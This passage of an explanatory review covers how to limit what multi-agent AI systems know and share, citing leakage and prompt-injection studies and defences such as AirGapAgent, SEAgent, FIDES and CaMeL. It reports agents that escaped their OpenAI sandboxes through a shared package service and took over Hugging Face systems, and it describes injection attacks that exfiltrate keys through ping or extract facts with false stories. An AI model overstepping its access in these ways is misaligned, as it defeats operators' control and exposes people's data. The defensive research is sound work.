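- Within those requests, 65% of the fields the agent sent were unnecessary.

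The 38% is the best guide to how often a request goes wrong. The 6,675 real-world tools mentioned in the abstract are those the researchers collected from an online marketplace, while their four agents used 121 functions. The files those agents read contained made-up personal data that the researchers had mixed with business records. An office that keeps payment dates and card numbers in separate files should see fewer leaks.

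El Yagoubi and colleagues also found, in a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, that agents sent unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. A tool that returns only the requested fields would prevent much of this by keeping unrequested data, such as card numbers, from reaching the model.

### Agents that speak for different people

Sometimes the other agent belongs to someone else, so the operator loses control of whatever it learns. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) studies this with 200 negotiations in which private facts affect the outcome. Between three and seven agents, each representing a different party, have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. In one scenario, a group negotiates an agreement to connect renewable energy to the grid. A commissioner named Ben must keep secret a large project that will soon need the power. His agent hints that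 he is in a hurry, which weakens his bargaining position.

The researchers ran the negotiations with and without an explicit list of facts the agent must not disclose. The figures below are the percentage of all private facts that leaked.

| Model | Without the list | With the list | Stated in full, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
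| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The abstract reports that GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% despite explicit instructions about what to withhold, but the detailed results give that figure for runs without those instructions. With the instructions, the rate was 25.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50.7% does come from runs with the instructions.

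Most of the leaks were hints rather than full statements. Juneja and colleagues asked a judge whether someone reading the conversation could infer the fact, a much stricter test than looking for the words. That is reasonable for a negotiation, since a good guess about the other side's deadline is nearly as useful as knowing it. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. The researchers guaranteed only that each task had a solution if everyone knew the private facts, so agents may have had to disclose some of them to reach a deal. The agents rarely reached one. Even GPT-4, which agreed most often, did so in only 9.2% of negotiations when it had the list.

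*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) looked at more ordinary conversations, such as one with a landlord or an employer. The study paired ten fictional people, each with about 147 remembered facts, across 49 situations, for 4,410 combinations. Seven small or mid-sized open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families played the agent that starts the conversation.

The seven models' average leakage rates look low, at 0.9% to 4.0%, because each rate is the number of facts the agent wrongly stated in full divided by the number it should have withheld. If an agent should have withheld 100 facts about a person in a conversation, a 4% rate would still mean it disclosed four of them.

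Longer conversations can increase leakage. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, leaked about 1.6% of the off-limits facts in one-turn conversations and 4.9% in six-turn ones. This is the rise of up to threefold cited in the abstract, but a larger Qwen model that also reasons at length showed no increase. Most models disclosed the most in the first turn or two, so limiting conversation length would not prevent much of the leakage.

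Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. They measure capability as the share of necessary facts that an agent passed on, and Qwen's 4-billion-parameter models outscored its 30-billion-parameter model on this measure. The result mainly shows that models that say more disclose more of everything, including what they should withhold.

### Why telling an agent to be discreet is a weak limit

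Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the agent to keep private information to itself reduces leakage, but unevenly. Sharma and colleagues put the average reduction at about 61%, but the leakage rates behind that average are several times higher than those they report for individual models. Their breakdown of six-turn conversations is more believable. In it, the instruction cut leakage by 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and by 16% for a larger Qwen model, and did nothing for Llama 3.1 8B. In AgentLeak, a privacy instruction cut output leaks from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. The agents seem to have applied it to what they told the user and largely ignored it when writing to each other.

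Pressure to complete a task can also outweigh an instruction to be discreet. Sharma and colleagues tried a prompt that stressed the importance of completing the task and told agents to share every necessary fact but nothing unnecessary or private. Leakage was 39% higher than without the prompt.

The model has to judge which facts are relevant, and it makes its mistakes on the ones that look relevant. When Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol every fact about a task, with a strong privacy instruction, it disclosed only 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. But it disclosed 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it did need, such as the medical appointment that explains why an employee is busy at ten. For facts that seemed to matter to the decision but didn't, the rate was 42.9%. The law firm's agents would probably never mention the partner's divorce while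 booking a hotel, but they would be more likely to reveal the purpose of the trip, because it came in the same sentence as the dates.

Models have similar trouble judging who is asking. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one party seeks another's private information, such as a bank account number. In the basic version, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holder always shared the information when the right recipient needed it, and always refused when nothing in the situation called for it and the asker had no claim to it. It failed mostly when a real process required the information but the wrong person asked, such as when a student was due a refund and a classmate, not the billing office, wanted the bank details. A web page that asks for the partner's passport number to complete a reservation would exploit the same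 weakness, since reservations sometimes require one.

Even an effective instruction leaves a risk that grows with use. Suppose it brings the chance of disclosing the client's name down to 3% per trip. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure over 50 trips is $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or about 78%. An agent that never received the name, and cannot look it up or work it out, has zero chance of disclosing it however many trips it books.

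## How can an agent's need to know be decided and enforced?

An operator who wants to withhold facts from an agent has to decide which facts the agent needs, and then make sure it can't get the others. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, least privilege, is that each user and program should have only the access it needs to do its job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies their approach to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component, because a limit that relies on the model's good behaviour fails whenever someone fools the model or it makes a mistake.

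### Contextual integrity and the law

Least privilege includes no method for working out what a task requires. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, comes closer to providing one. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Whether it fits depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

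If the booking agent sends the partner's passport number to a rail company that must check passengers' identities, all five features may be appropriate. The flow is wrong if the same agent sends the number to a hotel-comparison site instead. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the theory helps to judge whether an agent should share information it technically has permission to share.

Defining the norms is the hard part. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early privacy-conscious agent built on this theory, calls it an open problem. The paper mostly uses a one-line instruction to share whatever is necessary to achieve the goal, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

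Data-protection law has a similar rule, called data minimisation. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and limits how long an organisation may keep it. Article 25 requires organisations to build this into their systems, with defaults that restrict how much data they collect, how long they store it and who can access it. In the United States, the minimum-necessary standard in the HIPAA health-privacy rules requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to limit the health information they use or disclose, and to identify which staff need which kinds of record. The standard exempts disclosures to a provider for treatment, but an agent that only schedules appointments would have a hard time claiming that exemption.

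These laws protect individuals, so they cover the partner's passport number, which is personal data. The planned sale of the client's company is mostly a business secret, which the law firm protects through contracts, its professional duty of confidentiality and trade-secret law. In the US and the EU, trade-secret law covers information only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm that gives such information to every agent it runs might find it harder to prove that it took those steps.

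### A fixed list for each role

The simplest way to decide is for a developer or administrator to list in advance what information each agent may have, such as a booking agent or a payment agent. The lists stay the same whatever the task. Anyone can read and audit them, and instructions on a web page cannot change them.

But a list for a general-purpose assistant has to be very broad. Bagdasarian and colleagues took 26 facts about a person, such as age, allergies and email address, and labelled each one as appropriate or inappropriate to share in eight tasks. Six facts, including the social security number and home address, were inappropriate in every task. The other 20 were appropriate in some tasks but not others, so a single list that covered all eight tasks would have to allow all 20. Only eight facts had the same label for a doctor's appointment as for a film recommendation.

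Gemini Ultra, a language model, produced these labels, and the researchers then checked them by hand. Some are odd, such as the one that counted holiday preferences as appropriate for a job interview on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts. Only one of the 208 labels changed across 25 repeats of the labelling, which shows that the model was consistent but doesn't establish that its labels were right.

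The problem is smaller for a specialised agent. The firm's web-research agent does much the same thing each time, so a short list for it will rarely be wrong. But the list's author can still misjudge what a permitted tool can do. Claude Code once let its agent run `ping`, a command that tests a network connection, without human approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a code file to make the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. The keys would then leave the machine as part of an ordinary address lookup.

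SEAgent, the framework that Ji and colleagues built around their formal model of agents, is a more elaborate version of the fixed list. It uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules for the whole system that the programs in it can't change. Developers first attach labels to everything in the system. A tool's labels record what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how serious its effects are; whether its results are trustworthy; and whether they are personal. Each agent has a trustworthiness label, and each document database has a trustworthiness label and a privacy label.

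While the agents work, SEAgent records every movement of information between users, agents, tools and databases as an arrow in a graph. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. Depending on the rule, it then allows the action, denies it or asks the user. One rule blocks the email tool if highly sensitive personal data has flowed towards it. Another blocks actions with serious effects if they follow from untrusted outside text.

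Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material. The attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of a second benchmark, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent between 7% and 80% of the time, depending on the type, and again never against SEAgent. These results are strong, but they depend on correct labels, which a model assigned first and people then corrected.

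SEAgent rarely blocked legitimate work, with no false alarms on tasks that used one or two tools and a rate of about 5% on longer ones. Both false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled untrusted, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The law firm's assistant similarly reads hotel pages written by strangers before making a reservation, so the supplied rules would probably stop it from booking the trip. The firm would have to label certain travel sites as trusted or add a more specific rule that requires the partner's confirmation.

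SEAgent's bigger limitation for enforcing need to know is that it allows any action that no rule forbids. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, recommends refusing any action that no rule permits. SEAgent's rules also mainly govern what an agent does with a fact it already has, so an agent could hold the passport number for the entire trip without breaking a rule. The evidence for systems of several agents is thin. Ji and colleagues worked through one case, in which a malicious search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a door. Their larger multi-agent test ran without labels or rules and measured only speed, cost and task success.

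### A decision for each task

A trusted component can decide what an agent needs to know for each task, instead of relying on a permanent list. If it decides before any agent has read outside text, nobody outside can influence the decision.

AirGapAgent works like this. The user describes the task, for example booking a table at a restaurant. One model, the minimiser, reads this description and the user's full profile and selects the facts the task requires. A second model then talks to the restaurant with only those facts. Nothing the restaurant writes goes back to the minimiser. In symbols, if $t$ is the task, $U$ the profile, $q$ the outsider's question, $M$ the minimiser and $A$ the conversational agent, the reply is

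$$A\bigl(q,\, t,\, M(t, U)\bigr)$$

The question $q$ appears outside $M$, so even a perfect deception can extract no more than $M(t,U)$.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design with 20 invented people. An outsider asked for one fact at a time, either plainly or with a false story. In one story, aliens had invaded and the agent had to answer to save the Earth. The table shows the percentage of private facts that each agent protected in their easier test set.

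| Model | Full profile, plain question | Full profile, false story | Minimised profile, false story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

All these models are obsolete, and a current one would be less likely to be fooled by the story about aliens. The design is much less dated than the percentages because its protection doesn't depend on the second model detecting the deception.

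In a harder test with free-text answers, Gemini Ultra's protection under attack fell to 84%. Part of that drop seems to come from the scoring, which counted any answer other than a refusal as a failure. Protection for whether the person owned a pet was only 30%, even though the minimiser had removed that fact every time, so the agent was probably making up an answer.

The minimiser made mistakes. It withheld medications and social security numbers every time a task didn't need them, but it withheld unneeded names only 63% of the time and exercise hours 40% of the time. It also needed a clear description of the task. It withheld about 90% of the private facts when given both a general area and a specific task, but 57% when given only the general area, such as "recommend". A partner who types "sort out my trip" gives the minimiser little information about the task, so a cautious operator might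 have it ask for details before it releases anything. The minimiser can also remove too much, leaving the agent unable to answer legitimate questions.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a larger system called AgentSandbox in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent that starts with no personal information and can get it only through a minimiser. A firewall checks what passes between the temporary agent and the outside world, and a filter checks its results before the persistent agent reads them.

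They also tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against AgentSandbox and 44.4% of the time against an undefended agent. The paper's text mistakenly gives the second figure as 58.84%, which is the undefended agent's average task success under attack. Without an attack, AgentSandbox completed 82.0% of tasks and the undefended agent 83.8%. These scores are for the minimiser, firewall and filter together, and they measure successful attacks rather than the amount of data the temporary agent held. They are good evidence that the combination protects against attacks, but little evidence of how well the minimiser determines what the agent needs to know.

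AgentSandbox also adjusts its sharing rules after seeing how earlier tasks turned out. This spares users from writing rules, but it weakens the separation that makes AirGapAgent convincing. If an outside service makes tasks fail whenever it doesn't get a phone number, the system could learn over time to hand over phone numbers. Zhang and colleagues keep the firewall's rules fixed, which should limit the damage.

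In both designs a language model makes the decision, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that this comes with no guarantee. An ordinary security rule is precise enough to check, but nobody has a precise specification of "share only what the task needs", so nobody can prove that a model will follow it. The paper suggests translating plain-language instructions into formal rules and verifying the translation, but accepts that words like "sensitive" have no fixed meaning to verify against. For now, a minimiser will make mistakes, but an attacker has little chance to influence them, which is considerably better than letting the agent decide in the middle of a conversation with a stranger.

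### Access on request

Sometimes it only becomes clear during a task what information the agent needs. A doctor's office may ask about habits that the patient's instructions didn't mention, or a rail company may require a passport number only on some routes. Both AirGapAgent and AgentSandbox therefore let the agent request more information. In AirGapAgent, the request goes to the user, who can approve that one fact for that task.

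When the user decides, the usual error is to approve too much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among the main weaknesses of any security design, because people approve prompts they don't understand. The request may also come from an attacker. Bagdasarian and colleagues had a language model invent convincing reasons for sharing a given fact. A reason that persuades an agent might well persuade a busy lawyer when the agent passes it on.

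SEAgent's prompts show the flow of information that triggered them and briefly describe the rule. The user can refuse (the default), allow the action once, or always allow the pattern. The last option is risky because one hasty click creates a lasting exception. When an agent asks to hold a fact, the prompt could name the fact, the recipient and the purpose, and the approval could lapse when the task ends. The user would then see "passport number, to the rail company, for a ticket on 11 March", which is much easier to judge than a general request for access to personal data.

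Requests work best for the rare exception. If the agent needs approval for every name and date, the partner will soon approve everything.

### Enforcing the decision

Once someone has decided what an agent may access, a program outside the model has to enforce that decision. Security researchers call this program a reference monitor. It sits between the agent and everything the agent can read or change. It checks every request, including repeated ones, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. The operator, an administrator or the developer sets the rules, and nothing the agent reads can loosen them.

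Restrictions on an agent's access can fail through a single unguarded route. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 were running in separate OpenAI sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what a program can reach. They couldn't connect directly to the internet, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, and OpenAI had not restricted what that service would do on their behalf. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents used the service to make arbitrary internet requests and exchange messages between sandboxes. They then compromised Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them.

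The law firm could make the same mistake on a small scale. It might block the web-research agent from the partner's profile but let that agent search a shared memory containing the booking agent's notes from the last trip, including the partner's passport number.

### What a new sub-agent inherits

An orchestrator that creates a sub-agent can pass on its whole history, a selection or summary of it, or only the task. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) defines these options formally and adds a condition for each. A sub-agent given a selection should be able to access only what its parent selected, and one given only the task should have no access to the parent's memory.

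They then tested OpenClaw, the framework behind Ash and Jarvis. They told the main agent to read out a file whenever someone wrote "popcorn", then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. They changed the file's contents and wrote "popcorn" to the sub-agent. It read out the new version, so it had inherited both the instruction and the ability to open the file.

Cai and colleagues conclude that long-running OpenClaw sub-agents receive the parent's complete context, including the chat history. Their test does not fully establish this, because the popcorn rule could have reached the sub-agent through a file. They explain that OpenClaw gives sub-agents two shared instruction files, and that the model determines whether something is saved in a file or left in the chat. For an operator the result is much the same, since a rule meant for one agent reached another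 that had no use for it.

OpenClaw also gave the sub-agents all but four of the parent's tools. The four it withheld were all for managing sessions, so the sub-agents still had web browsing, file access and, in this set-up, the command line. A sub-agent that only has to tell a joke needs none of these. Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other developers, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, so a better model is unlikely to solve the problem.

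Other frameworks pass on less by default. Cai and colleagues examined two open-source alternatives, Agent Zero and Hermes, that start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role. They found that both frameworks keep inheritance narrow by convention, with no rule that enforces it. Claude Code, as described earlier, withholds the orchestrator's conversation from every sub-agent except a fork. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of delegation, describes similar isolation in OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. An operator can't assume that a boundary designed for efficiency will survive the next update.

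Passing on only the task is the best default, but the orchestrator writes the task and may include unnecessary facts, as the agents in AgentLeak often did, so a minimiser has to check that message too.

One of the two controls Cai and colleagues propose divides the parent's memory into labelled segments and gives a sub-agent only those its role permits. Their example uses three levels, rising from public to task-local to privileged. With only these levels, a booking agent cleared to see the passport number would also be cleared to see the card number. Need to know requires separate compartments within the same level, which their formal definition would allow but their example doesn't include.

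The other control is a registry that fixes each sub-agent's tools when the parent creates it. Nobody can add tools later, and a parent can't grant a permission it lacks, which stops an agent from gaining power by creating a stronger sub-agent. This rule also means that the law firm's orchestrator would need permission to use the card before it could create a payment agent. The firm can avoid this by setting up the payment agent itself, so the card never passes through the orchestrator. Cai and colleagues argue from the design that both controls would block their attacks, but they don't report measurements.

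### What to delete when the task ends

An agent's need for a fact normally ends with the task, so its access should end then too. AgentSandbox does this by shutting down the temporary agent, which erases the facts in its context and any malicious instruction it picked up. The facts may still survive in logs, saved files or the results the temporary agent returned to the persistent agent.

SEAgent clears every agent's context after the agents handle each user request. But it keeps a record of all past requests and tool results, and a model chooses which of them to bring back for the next request. If the payment agent read the card number from a file, the number is still in that agent's record, so the operator has to delete it there too.

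Revoking a fact early is harder when several agents have copies. According to Cai and colleagues, a running sub-agent works from a snapshot, so a correction to the parent's memory doesn't reach it. In one test, the main agent checked a shared file marked "SAFE", a sub-agent changed it to "COMPROMISED", and the main agent still recorded that it had verified the file as safe. Their remedy is a shared log of changes that an agent checks before relying on anything it inherited. This could stop an agent from acting on a cancelled travel date, but it wouldn't remove a passport number from the agent's context, where a prompt injection could still extract it. To withdraw a secret, the operator should shut down the agent that has it and start a new one.

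After the trip, the law firm could delete the sub-agents' contexts, notes and saved files, and withdraw any access it had granted in response to requests. It would have to keep the receipt and the booking reference, but no agent needs the passport number to store those.

### The law firm's access table

Suppose the firm applies no limits. Every sub-agent inherits the orchestrator's full history and memory and can open the settings file. By the time the payment agent has paid for the trip, each of the five agents holds all ten facts, which makes 50 entries. The next table shows which entries remain if each agent holds only the facts its part of the task requires.

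| Fact | Orchestrator | Calendar | Web research | Booking | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's name | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Partner's name | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Partner's passport number | – | – | – | On request | – |
| Client's name | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Purpose of the trip | – | – | – | – | – |
| Exact dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Card number | – | – | – | – | Yes |
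| Calendar password | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| File-server address | – | – | – | – | – |
| System prompt | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **1** | **2 or 3** | **2** |

The number of entries falls from 50 to 13, or to 14 if a reservation requires the passport number. The web-research agent, which reads pages written by strangers, gets one fact instead of ten.

Some of these entries are debatable. The orchestrator has the firm's name because its system prompt contains it, and the firm could rewrite the prompt. The payment agent has the name because the card is in the firm's name. Nobody needs the purpose of the trip, but the partner typed it into the request. The partner could leave it out, or a minimiser could remove it before the orchestrator reads the message. The card number and the password are in the table because the agents use them, but an agent can sometimes use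 a credential without holding it.

To enforce the table, the firm has to change its files and tools as well as its instructions. The card number and the calendar password are in the same settings file, so the firm must separate them to keep the calendar agent from reading the card number. It also has to remove the file-server address from the instruction file that every agent loads. The calendar tool should return only free days, because the appointments probably mention the client.

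## Which agent may pass what to which?

The law firm's access table sets out which agents may hold each fact, but it doesn't stop an agent from passing a fact it may hold to one that shouldn't have it. For example, the orchestrator has the client's name and exchanges messages throughout the task with the booking agent, which has no use for the name. The firm therefore also needs rules about which agents may pass each fact to which others.

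### Rules from before language models

In 1973 David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula published a mathematical model of military secrecy for computers. It ranks files and programs by level, for instance from unclassified to top secret. A program may not read a file above its own level, and it may not write to a file below it. The second rule stops a program with top-secret clearance from copying what it has read into a public file. Like any other program, an AI agent could do this by mistake or because someone has tampered with it.

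Confidentiality levels alone are too coarse to enforce need-to-know. The card number and the client's name are about equally confidential, but the payment agent needs only the card number. Bell and LaPadula therefore combined levels with categories, so a reader needs both a high enough level and the right category.

Dorothy Denning generalised this in 1976 with the lattice, a set of labels ordered by strictness. Data may move only to a place whose label is at least as strict as the data's own. Any two labels also have a least strict label that covers both, and the system gives that label to data combined from the two. A report that draws on a payroll file and a medical file therefore gets a label at least as strict as either file's.

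The Chinese Wall rule, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989, deals with conflicts of interest by basing what a consultant may read on what she has already read. She may begin with any company's files. Once she has opened one bank's files, she may not open a rival bank's, but she may still open an oil company's.

Suppose the law firm and the firm advising the buyer in the same sale share a hosted booking agent. Once the agent has read one firm's travel plans, the rule bars it from reading the other firm's files. But it could still leave a note about those plans in a shared list of hotels, where a different agent working for the other firm might read it. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar anyone who has read one company's confidential files from writing anywhere except in that company's files.

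Unlike a consultant, who can't forget what she has read, a new agent can start with an empty context. Running a separate agent for each client firm is therefore simpler than tracking one agent's history, provided the agents share no memory. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives an example of a similar policy, in which each customer has a sub-agent that can access only that customer's data. In the paper's system, Elba, an agent acts by writing a short program, and a checker rejects any program containing an operation the policy doesn't allow. A sub-agent gets its parent's policy or a stricter one, so an agent restricted to one client's data can't create a sub-agent with access to another's.

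### Labels that list the permitted readers

Information-flow control puts these ideas into practice by labelling data, working out new labels when data is combined, and checking the label before the data goes anywhere. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind for AI agents at Microsoft, called FIDES. One form of label it can use is the set of people who may read an item. If $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the permitted readers of two items, a text that draws on both has the readers

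$$S_{xy} = S_x \cap S_y$$

The set $S_{xy}$ of permitted readers for the combination contains only those who may read both items. Before a tool sends the combined text out, FIDES compares this set with the set $R$ of everyone who would receive it, such as the members of a group chat. It allows the call only if $R \subseteq S_{xy}$, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Costa and colleagues list human users in these sets, but the same rule for combining sets works for agents. The first three rows below come from the law firm's access table, and the other two come from applying that rule.

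| Item | Agents that may read it |
|---|---|
| Exact dates | Orchestrator, calendar, web research, booking |
| Partner's name | Orchestrator, calendar, booking |
| Client's name | Orchestrator |
| Dates and partner's name together | Orchestrator, calendar, booking |
| Dates and client's name together | Orchestrator |

If the orchestrator writes a summary of the trip that includes the dates and the client's name, only the orchestrator may read it. The system blocks the summary from reaching the booking agent, even though that agent may read the dates. The summary's label depends on what information went into it, so no model has to judge how sensitive it sounds, and rewording it doesn't change who may read it.

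Like SEAgent, FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines the two counts as untrusted. Security researchers call these integrity labels. An operator can require that no untrusted data influence a serious action such as a payment.

The check on readers limits where data can go even after an attack has succeeded. The check on trust, used alone, lets an agent send a secret anywhere as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues say such a release can be assumed to be intentional. A need-to-know rule can't rely on that assumption, because the agents in AgentLeak shared unnecessary facts when nobody was attacking them.

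### Why labels grow stricter

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced a given sentence. FIDES therefore gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read.

This soon causes trouble at the law firm. The partner's request names the client, so once the orchestrator has read it, only the orchestrator may read whatever it writes. It can't even ask the calendar agent for free days in the second week of March. Splitting the request with a model afterwards doesn't help, because each part inherits the label of the whole request.

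The firm has to separate the fields before a model reads them. It could give the partner a form with separate boxes for the client and the week, and have ordinary software label each box. FIDES can label every field of a tool result separately, so a calendar search could return free days with one label and the names of other clients with a stricter one. By default, FIDES treats the user's messages as public, which would let the client's name go to anyone, so the firm would also have to change that setting.

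Even with separate fields, labels tend to become stricter as a task goes on, because each item the agent reads can remove permitted readers but never add any. After a dozen results, the agent may have nobody left to write to. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls this label explosion. When every item carries every restriction, the labels no longer distinguish one item from another.

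One remedy is to work out which messages influenced a reply, regenerate it from those alone, and label it accordingly. Costa and colleagues describe this method but don't use it, and Christodorescu and colleagues still consider precise tracking through a language model an open problem. Someone with authority can also release an item, as the partner might do by approving the dates for the booking agent, but frequent approvals reduce the agent's autonomy.

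### Planning with sealed variables

An agent can avoid the stricter label by handling a fact without reading it. Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which he proposed as a defence against prompt injection, makes this possible. One model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted material. A second, quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. A program between them stores the quarantined model's output as named variables and shows the planning model only the names.

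At the law firm, a hotel booking could work like this:

1. The orchestrator, as the planning model, asks the calendar tool for free days. The program stores the answer as `dates`.
2. The quarantined model reads the hotel pages and chooses a hotel. The program stores its choice as `hotel`.
3. The orchestrator instructs the booking tool to reserve `hotel` for `dates`.
4. The program replaces the names with the actual values and makes the call.

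CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, develops this pattern. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that its planning model turns the user's request into a program, and the material the quarantined model reads can't change that program. But an attacker who replaces the account number on an invoice can still send the payment to the wrong person, even though every step follows the plan. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy checks this record. Girrens and Wang note that this protection depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

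Both designs hide what the tools return, but not what the user types. The planning model reads the partner's request in full because the request comes from a trusted person. A sealed variable can help an operator keep the client's name from the orchestrator only if the name arrives in a field separate from the request.

Some plans also depend on what is inside a variable. For example, an agent asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list has to read them. FIDES seals an item in a variable only if reading it would make the context's label stricter, and the planning model can still open the variable and accept that change. It can also send a question to a quarantined model that must answer in a fixed format. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among five weekdays at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. An operator may decide to let such short answers through because they leave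 little room for a secret or a planted instruction, although a single bit could still reveal which of two clients the partner is visiting.

On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and attacks, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when it enforced suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks worked against every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so sealing variables was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

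Zhou and colleagues show that a model can read untrusted material without having to give up its tools. In Elba, a sub-agent can read a stranger's web page in a separate compartment. The sub-agent's label becomes stricter, which limits the tools it can use from then on, but the parent's label stays the same because the result comes back sealed.

The researchers tested this with AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, an office chat service. They made the test unusually severe by forcing every sub-agent that read a planted instruction to carry it out. None of the 735 attacks on each of four recent models succeeded with the policies on, compared with 114 to 310, depending on the model, with them off. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351.

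### Agents that remember earlier requests

A stored fact can cause harm long after the agent first read it. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent retrieves an invoice with a false account number on Monday, but the harm occurs only after the user asks it on Tuesday to pay. The law firm's stored passport number could resurface similarly.

The SPA system stores each result as a value, a label and a description of the result's format, why it was fetched and what it represents. When a new request arrives, the planning model sees only the description. The firm's orchestrator could therefore see that a passport number exists and plan to give it to the booking tool without seeing the number itself.

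Before any tool runs, the planning model must write the whole plan in a small language with steps for retrieving stored results, calling tools, processing text with a quarantined model, displaying output, branching and repeating. A checker then follows the labels through the plan and restores the original label of any result the plan retrieves. If a step would send data to a tool that isn't allowed to receive it, SPA rejects the plan. The model can't try again, because it could then keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed.

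SPA was designed mainly to stop attacks, and it has a gap as a need-to-know system because the planning model also receives records of earlier requests. If the partner named a client in January, the planning model could still receive that name in March unless the firm edited or deleted those records.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attack runs. Turning off the label checks raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 0.4%, so planning in advance provided nearly all the protection. The checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the rejected plans would have used results from untrusted sources in actions that required trusted input.

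They then spread each task over several requests. Attack success was 0.3% without label checks and 0.2% with them, and in two of the successful attacks with label checks, SPA had already rejected the plan. Showing the planning model the stored values, with the label checks off, raised task completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%. Hiding the passport number from the orchestrator might therefore lower task completion only slightly. The researchers concede that their attacks barely tested whether a stored instruction could take effect later.

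### How adding agents spreads a fact

Most of these tests measure attacks, but Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied how facts spread among cooperating agents both with and without an attacker. They followed one protected fact in each of 485 AgentLeak scenarios. They ran every scenario in six arrangements, using the model Qwen3-32B and LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. The smallest arrangement had only the original two agents, and the others added agents that weren't permitted to receive the fact.

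| Arrangement | Scenarios in which an added agent received the fact, without an attack |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents, all connected | 45.6% |
| Seven agents, all connected | 44.1% |
| Ten agents, all connected | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% |

The figure for the smallest arrangement is zero by definition, because it has no added agents. With an attacker inside the system, the figure for the hierarchy rose to 52.2%, the highest in the study. Adding agents hardly changed whether the fact leaked, as the share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% throughout, but it exposed the fact to agents that had no right to it. Ten connected agents did no worse than four.

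The study's third measure is inconsistent with the others. The fact reportedly reached an unauthorised recipient in 84.3% to 86.0% of scenarios. By the paper's definitions, each of those scenarios should also count as a leak, so the share can't be higher than 62.8%. One of the measures must work differently from its description, so the comparison between arrangements is more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

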